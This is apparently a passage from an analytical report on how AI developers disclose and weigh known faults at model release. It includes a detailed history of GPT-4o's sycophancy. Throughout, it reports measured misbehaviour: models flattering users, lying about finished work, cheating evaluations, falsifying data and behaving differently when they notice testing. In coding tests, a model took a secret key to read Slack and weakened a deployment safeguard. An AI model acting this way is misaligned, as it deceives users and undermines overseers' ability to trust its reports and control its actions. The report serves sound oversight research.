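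When Anthropic compared its grader's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A grader that rated every mild case as moderate would pass this check but greatly inflate a count of moderate and severe cases. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge replies to people in serious distress, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Anthropic has at least published the instructions it gives its graders, so outsiders can have another company's model apply them to public conversations and see how much the rates change.

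## What developers disclose when they release a model

System cards, which some developers call model cards, are better evidence of what a developer knew when it released a model than measurements of how often faults occur in use. Most of the results in a card date from before the release, while measurements in use come after it. A developer that reports a fault in its card can't later claim that nobody had noticed it.

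Developers sometimes revise their system cards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September, and OpenAI revised it on three dates that month. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't include the sentence about limitations that now accompanies this claim in the card. Anyone judging what OpenAI told the public on release day needs the card's first version.

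A card also shows what the developer decided more clearly than why. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that an outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. When a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement.

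### Faults on record at seven releases

The table below lists faults from seven releases. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra card, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*. Those for GPT-6.2 Astra also come from passages quoted by the blogger Zvi (thezvi). The rest come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Anthropic's (2026) summaries of its own cards, and the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The tests differ, so rates can be compared only within a row. Developers rarely say why they released a model despite a particular fault, so the last column often gives the explanation they offered alongside the result instead.

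| Model | Fault | Measured rate | Previous model | Reason or explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 19% with reasoning, 23% without | 7% | None |
| | Lies under pressure | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | 43% | None |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Oversteps instructions in coding work | Severe cases: 0.01% | Severe cases: 0.01%; milder ones slightly rarer in several categories | Nearly all cases are of low severity |
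| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Unacceptable replies on gore, difficult prompts | 29.7% | 13.3% | OpenAI will monitor use and adjust safeguards |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Hallucination | No rate under "known limitations" | No comparison there | A general limitation of such models |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Severe overstepping in coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% | Better aligned than its predecessor; extra monitoring |
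| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Harmful replies to requests that could reinforce disordered eating | 4.36% | 3.11% | Gap within the margin of error in Anthropic's own app; model below the higher risk thresholds |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Leaves known obstacles out of its reports | Not in the overview | Less often | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |

Grok 4.1's faults are the closest to those that training for approval can produce. xAI used a test from Sharma and colleagues in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4.1 went along with the user about three times as often as Grok 4. xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers in a neutral setting. On a test of that size, a rise from 43% to 46% could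 easily be due to chance, though a rise to 49% probably isn't.

xAI did not comment on either increase. It wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy. This can be true if the rate was even higher before that training, but xAI published no such figure. The card also contains no evidence on whether users preferred Grok 4.1 to Grok 4. xAI promoted its "more natural, fluid dialogue", and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the two versions took the top places on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. The combination fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that warmer models make more errors. But a score for empathy isn't a measure of user preference, and one release can't show that the warmth caused the sycophancy.

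In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, some faults became more common with GPT-5.5, including treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI concluded that the model had a low propensity for severe misalignment. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports a larger change in a milder fault, lying about finished work. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

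Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are mixed too. When developers used the model directly, the share of harmless replies on disordered eating fell from 96.89% to 95.64%, which means the share of harmful replies rose by about 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36%. Opus 5.5 did better than the smaller Sonnet 5.5 on most of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery, and Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. But on MASK, Opus 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than either Sonnet model. A developer could truthfully describe the same model as more honest or less honest, depending on the test.

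Google's entry is the least informative. For more on the limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the company refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its cards can also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of the card for Gemini 4 Argon, then its flagship, to 13 October 2026. Later that month, Zvi wrote in *AI #192* that Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon had largely invalidated his look at Argon's cards.

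### Better than the last model

There is a sound argument behind the comparison with a predecessor. If the alternative to releasing a new model is leaving the old one in service, and the new one fails half as often, replacing the old one reduces harm. But this only holds if people use the new model in the same way. Expected harm is

number of uses × rate of faults × harm per fault

In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for severe misbehaviour on 54,218 coding tasks and Astra received 34. At those rates, Sol would take about 1,350 severe actions in a million tasks and Astra about 630. If people trusted Astra with three million tasks instead of one million, its total would rise to about 1,890. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves. In *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the company calling the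 model the best-aligned it had released, yet probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

The choice of predecessor matters as well. Astra's rate of severe misbehaviour, 0.063%, is less than half the 0.135% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. It can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.01% OpenAI reported for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in April, because OpenAI had since changed the tasks and increased the kinds of misbehaviour it tracked from six to eleven. Readers of the cards therefore can't tell whether Astra was better or worse than GPT-5.5, even though its reported rate is about six times higher.

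Small declines can also add up. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable replies from OpenAI's fast models fell over three updates, from 92.4% with GPT-5.1 to 90.8%, 84.5% and then 81.0% with GPT-5.5. The failure rate therefore rose from 7.6% to 19%, although these aren't rates in everyday use because the prompts were chosen to be difficult. OpenAI did not mark the last decline as statistically significant, so on its own it might be noise, or the test may have been too small to detect a real decline. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a decline of this kind.

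A developer that bases a release on a comparison with an earlier model may also have been wrong about the earlier model, and any such mistake carries over to the new release. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared it with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model already on the market. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

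Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on the basis that its alignment risk was very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models (*System Card*, 2026). An absolute judgement like this can be wrong, but it requires the developer to state how much risk is acceptable. Without such a limit, a developer could justify any level of harm by showing that a model was better than the last one. A company whose first chatbot lied in 90% of cases could release versions that lied in 89%, 88% and so on, and truthfully claim progress each time.

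Some of Astra's results come without a comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave it hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed to be accessible. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI's card has no figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so the result can't support the claim that Astra was better.

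On a different test, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra had often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that Anthropic states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, though the paper doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

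OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Zvi replied that he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow with each model, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. That seems right for tests that models can recognise, although it is a prediction rather than a measurement.

### Rare in use, or offset by a safeguard

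At ten million coding tasks a day, a severe-fault rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 severe faults daily. OpenAI warns that its coding simulations are more informative about risks inside the company than about risks from use by customers, whose work differs. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the faults involve. The examples for Astra include taking a secret access key from a running service to read Slack messages, and changing a safeguard so that unreviewed code could be deployed. Most such incidents would be repairable, but a few might not be.

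The same argument doesn't cover milder faults, because they aren't rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for lower-severity misbehaviour, including exaggerating confidence and claiming success too readily, on 13.6% of tasks, down from 19.5% for Sol. A user who relies on a false report of finished work could lose a day or ship a faulty product, and a developer that looks only at severe cases will not count that harm.

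Safeguards can justify releasing a flawed model if they work against its particular flaw. OpenAI tested whether instructions on when to ask the user for permission reduce unintended actions in office software, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. It ran each model with and without the instructions on tasks designed to provoke mistakes.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes without the instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
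| Unintended outcomes with the instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The instructions more than halved Sol's rate but changed Astra's only slightly, so most of Astra's advantage came from the model itself. Astra's rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% with the instructions, which is probably noise. The argument depends on evidence like this, which shows readers how much the safeguard contributes.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, but said it was confident in releasing the model because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The monitoring OpenAI added for customers covers conversations in which Astra uses tools, so it does little about flattery in ordinary conversations.

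OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 Instant included a promise to continue monitoring the affected categories after launch and to adjust the safeguards as appropriate. This may work well for prohibited content, which software can detect and block. But users encounter the fault while the company measures it, and OpenAI did not say what failure rate would make it withdraw the model.

Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering requests they should refuse), so it changed which high-risk requests they would refuse. Zvi writes that this partly solved the problem. OpenAI's overview describes no comparable fix for the models' tendency to omit known obstacles. The company was probably testing for a similar problem before it released GPT-6.2, since its October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a test called "Blocker Deception".

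### Below the threshold, or worth the benefits

Safety frameworks, such as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), set capability thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below its Critical level for cybersecurity, which applies to models that could attack many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but not as having reached its higher threshold for new ones.

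A model can be below every such threshold and still flatter its users, invent facts or lie about its work. Being below a threshold is a good reason to conclude that a model won't enable a particular catastrophe, but it isn't evidence about these everyday faults.

A developer may still release a model that reaches a threshold in its framework. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement. In these cases, the framework determined which protections the model needed rather than whether the public could use it. However, OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

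The benefits of a model could justify some harm, as they do with medicines, but developers usually describe those benefits only in general terms. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on GPT-5.5 should reduce misuse while preserving beneficial uses. Anthropic put stricter limits on biology research with Opus 5.5 than with Sonnet 5.5, and acknowledged that the restricted capabilities could do good as well as harm. Neither company published an estimate comparing the benefits with the harms.

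Such an estimate would be difficult for any product, and especially for a sycophantic chatbot. If the developer measures benefit by users' ratings, it counts flattery they enjoy as a benefit, whether or not it helps them.

### Openness and the appearance of safety

Four of the seven models in the table are OpenAI's. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have the most faults. It has published many comparisons between its models, including unfavourable ones. The number of faults the public can learn about from a developer is roughly

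faults in the model × share the developer finds × share it publishes

Suppose one developer's model has 10 faults, and the developer finds 80% of them and publishes 90% of those it finds, so readers see about seven. Another developer's model has 30 faults, but that developer finds only 30% of them and publishes 20% of those, so readers see about two. The first model looks almost four times as bad as the second, although it has a third as many faults.

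Independent tests reduce this bias because the tester examines every model in the same way and publishes the results even if the developer would not. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models with much lower rates come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cards supply most of the table.

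But openness doesn't predict safety in every respect. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the conclusions. It also helps OpenAI test models before release, and Anthropic uses its tests, so those companies may be better prepared for its methods than their rivals.

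Disclosure remains largely the developer's choice. In September 2026, OpenAI published a reporting policy it called voluntary, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Even detailed model cards leave things out. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that both companies described tests without giving all the results. Some models have had no card on release day, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published one for Grok 4 in August 2025, and readers needed its measurements to see from the Grok 4.1 card that sycophancy had nearly tripled.

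The bias can also work in the developer's favour, because a company decides which tests to run, which results to put first and when to replace a test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training that lowers the reward for deception and sycophancy, a sensible response to the earlier results. But xAI measured honesty with a modified version of MASK, so a lower score wouldn't by itself show that the model was more honest than Grok 4.1. Running both the old and new tests would solve this, and OpenAI has done so for some measures by publishing Astra's scores on updated tests.

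Voluntary disclosure can also be used against the developer, because a card that reports a measured fault gives critics and plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it. A company that never ran the test can say it didn't know. In the terms of the release model, publishing can raise λ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, even though the fault is no worse. This gives companies a reason to test and publish less. Customers could reverse the incentive by treating a missing result as a bad one. For example, a bank choosing between two chatbots could refuse to consider a model without a published sycophancy rate, or have someone else measure it first.

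## GPT-4o from launch to retirement

Outsiders know more about GPT-4o than about any other flawed chatbot. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI launched it, updated it, reversed an update, withdrew it, brought it back and retired it. The company has explained some of these decisions. Much of the other evidence comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

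### A launch on the eve of Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to show new AI features at its developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, report that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. Their sources, all anonymous, said that safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but she said this date could not move.

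A Washington Post article from July 2024, which the Sun Journal carried, reported that safety testing of GPT-4o took a single week. People inside the company disagreed about whether that was enough. Three people described pressure to hurry, and one complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A representative of the team that tests for catastrophic risks confirmed that testing took a week. He considered this sufficient but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

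In April, the safety team agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Such a fallback makes a bad result much easier to act on because the company can keep its launch date, but it only works if the results arrive in time. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not completed or verified all the tests by the launch. The safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

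One source told Kahn and colleagues that a researcher later found GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views or do things. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and said it would not release a model with a high risk. The company replied that the later tests used a flawed method, and that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

None of this means that OpenAI knew in May 2024 that GPT-4o was sycophantic. The hurried tests looked for catastrophic harm, including the ability to persuade people to change their minds, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing with them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists self-harm, disinformation and bias among the subjects outside testers covered. The most relevant early warning concerned attachment to the chatbot. Outside testers of the new voice mode often thanked it, and they told it "I'll miss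 you" when the testing ended. OpenAI responded by starting its first study of users' emotional well-being, which it carried out with MIT.

Lawyers who later sued OpenAI allege that it put engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. The reports of hurried testing, however, come from employees, and an OpenAI representative confirmed how long the tests took.

### The version that users preferred

By April 2025, OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Some colleagues objected because they didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

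In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders also received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to this new behaviour.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, a version known internally as HH clearly won the A/B tests.

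OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

OpenAI agrees that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts, and it called the release "the wrong call". Its account differs from the one in the Times on how clear the warning was, because OpenAI maintained that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it in the formal review. But the Times account is more convincing on what staff knew, because three employees described the channel, OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague,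 and the company acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

OpenAI already considered flattery a fault. Fortune quotes the company's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, as stating that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own. A test might have settled the matter. Without one, the Model Behavior team had only its judgement to set against the A/B figures.

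### How the thumbs-up signal tipped the balance

According to OpenAI, its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. The new thumbs-up signal and the changes to memory and data together weakened the primary signal's influence, although each had looked like an improvement on its own.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a user describes a bad idea and the model is equally likely, before reinforcement learning, to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.20 higher. The thumbs-up signal reduces that lead by 0.08, and the changes to memory and data each have the same effect as reducing it by 0.07. After training, the share of flattering answers is

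1 / (1 + e^(lead/β))

With β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, at 0.1, the results are:

| Changes in the update | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 12% |
| Memory only, or data only | 0.13 | 21% |
| Thumbs-up signal only | 0.12 | 23% |
| All three | −0.02 | 55% |

Together, the three changes make flattery the more common answer, though none of them does so alone. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before the launch, but it had no test for sycophancy and so did not measure this change directly.

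OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User preferences had apparently shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way before the launch hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers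 kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

These passages rely on anonymous people involved in the training, and ziyunli's notes are second-hand. If these accounts are accurate, staff had warned about the training method itself before anyone tried HH.

### Back to a version with the same fault

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". The company had expected a fairly subtle change.

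Users quickly posted examples of the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

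By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Public complaints had overridden the A/B results. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, but anyone could read and judge the answers those users posted.

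The restored version dated from late March and was known internally as GG. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". HH was the latest update and GG was the one before it, so his criticism covered both. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

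OpenAI publicly described GG's behaviour as "more balanced". That was probably true compared with HH, but neither of the company's two posts about the incident mentioned that GG was also too sycophantic. GG is a clearer case of a known problem than HH because the chief executive had publicly acknowledged the fault before the company restored the model.

OpenAI had reasons for choosing GG. It wanted to remove HH quickly, GG had already been running for weeks, and the company promised further fixes. But some version of GPT-4o remained the default until August, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of how sycophantic GG was or how much the later fixes helped during those months.

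The sycophancy of GG, the March version, also suggests that the thumbs-up signal was only part of the cause. According to OpenAI, that signal was new in the April update, so it can't explain GG's sycophancy. Training on side-by-side choices might explain it, if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, but if it contributed to them, the versions OpenAI kept probably did more harm than HH, the version it withdrew. HH was in service for less than a week, while ChatGPT's harmful conversations with some users went on through the spring and summer.

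OpenAI was unlikely to notice such cases on its own at the time, because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to challenge delusions. The removal set off a large protest among users, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

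Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies had long judged new models mainly by test scores and paid too little attention to what people lose when a model they rely on for work or companionship disappears. This helps explain why OpenAI misjudged the reaction. But the company already had some evidence of how attached people could become. Its study with MIT had found more emotional content in the conversations of ChatGPT's heaviest users, some of whom used pet names.

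OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. By then, it knew much more about the risks than it had in April. The press had reported on users with delusions. The Wall Street Journal had also analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims. People choose which conversations to post, so this analysis can't show how common such claims were. OpenAI's A/B test figures indicated that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

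The protest still succeeded. The reversal is well documented because it happened in public. The company's internal reasoning at the time is less well documented, and it would have made the same decision whether it wanted to keep subscribers or respect their wishes.

Restricting GPT-4o to subscribers greatly reduced the number of people who used it. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a menu for every new conversation. However, the people willing to do this were probably the most attached to it, and some may have been among those it could harm most.

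In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media confirmed that OpenAI had a safer alternative. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend.

### A target for daily users

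In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said users would be able to choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

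OpenAI could have pursued its target for daily users without flattery, by offering faster answers or new features. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, describes the company's aim as helping users "thrive and reach their goals", and says that return visits show whether ChatGPT is useful. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to a flattering model than to a critical one, so return visits can rise because of flattery as well as usefulness. Turley also presented the daily-user target alongside the complaint that the safer model lacked appeal, which made a warmer model an obvious way to meet the target.

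In early December, after Google had released a widely praised model, Altman declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Such signals, which include one-click ratings, had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also considerably increased daily use. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects.

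The alarm wasn't unusual. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explains that the company does this when it wants staff to concentrate on a single goal. The choice of method matters more than the alarm. "Better use" of signals could mean giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had promised after the April rollback, or returning to the method that staff had warned about.

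Unhealthy reliance rose with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. Such an instruction would make one worry about this kind of change, but OpenAI has not linked the two.

### Retirement

During a livestream in late October 2025, users asked about GPT-4o more than anything else. Altman said that some users loved the model but that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026.

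OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal wrote that it could be hundreds of thousands. The share was low partly because the total included free users, whom OpenAI didn't allow to select GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model.

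The Journal reported another reason in an article that To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved too*. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits what Altman had said in October. It is also compatible with the official reason, since the risk gave OpenAI a motive to retire GPT-4o and low use meant that fewer customers would object. Lawyers suing the company believe their cases pushed it to act.

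Many users saw the retirement as a serious loss. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said the persona she talked to made her more confident and comfortable. She feared that losing the model could lead some people to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that demanded Altman's retirement instead.

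A statement from the #keep4o movement rejects the description of GPT-4o as excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous. It says people relied on the model for professional, creative and clinical stability, and objects that OpenAI silently moved users to "Safety Models" without their consent. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in only about 27% of the movement's posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits*.

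Other accounts describe harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involve GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites an October 2026 Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting after extended conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these cases also involved other models, and the count doesn't establish that any chatbot caused them.

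The petitions and lists of cases can't show whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed. People with strong feelings about a model are more likely to sign a petition or contact a support group, and those who died can't be asked whether the chatbot influenced them. Estrella may be right that GPT-4o saved his life, even if it helped endanger someone else.

The decision to retire GPT-4o depended on whether its users would do better or worse with the newer models. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, but a safety test doesn't measure what someone loses when a familiar companion disappears. OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from randomly chosen groups at different times and asking users in every group how they were doing. This would have kept some people on a riskier model for longer, so it would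 have needed safeguards.

### Indifference or faulty measurement

OpenAI's 2025 posts and the Times reconstruction largely agree on why the company released HH, but they differ on how long OpenAI had known about the wider danger. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of even a year earlier.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's concerns back to 2020. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, then used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some employees considered Replika's use of the technology too risky, while others argued that adults should be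 free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had debated the danger years earlier. Personal use of ChatGPT may well have grown quickly in 2024 and 2025, as OpenAI says, but given that earlier debate, the growth can't fully explain why there was no test.

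Faulty measurement is still a good explanation for the release of HH. The A/B test favoured it, and no formal test measured the fault that the Model Behavior team had noticed. But what a company measures depends partly on its priorities. OpenAI tracked return visits for about two years before it had a release test for behaviour its own rules discouraged. According to Georgetown Law's brief, the company had also substantially reduced its safety workforce in the year before the update. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly half of its safety researchers had resigned within six months in 2024, so some of that loss was not the company's choice.

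Measurement explains much less about the later decisions, because OpenAI knew the models were sycophantic and gave other things priority. It restored GG for its abilities after Altman had already called it too sycophantic. In August, it restored GPT-4o under pressure from subscribers, although it had a less sycophantic model in service.

OpenAI was willing to spend money and effort on the problem, but less willing to give up abilities or customers. It withdrew HH within days, studied the emotional effects of its product and built a less flattering successor. It also tried twice to retire GPT-4o, and succeeded the second time, when few people still used the model.

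A sycophancy test in April 2025 would probably have stopped HH if OpenAI had required each update to be no more sycophantic than the one before. The same rule would have let the company keep GG, because GG was the version HH would have been compared with. Only a fixed limit on sycophancy could have ruled out GG as well, and OpenAI would then have had to accept a chatbot that was worse at mathematics and coding until it had a better one.

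## Other flawed releases, and models that were held back

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o may have depended on circumstances specific to that release. Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also released chatbots after warnings about their behaviour, while in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held a model back. Every case raises the same questions about what people knew beforehand, what rivals were doing, what the company decided, and what made it change course. It also matters whether human feedback caused the fault, because changing the ratings won't fix a fault with another cause.

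### Bing's chatbot

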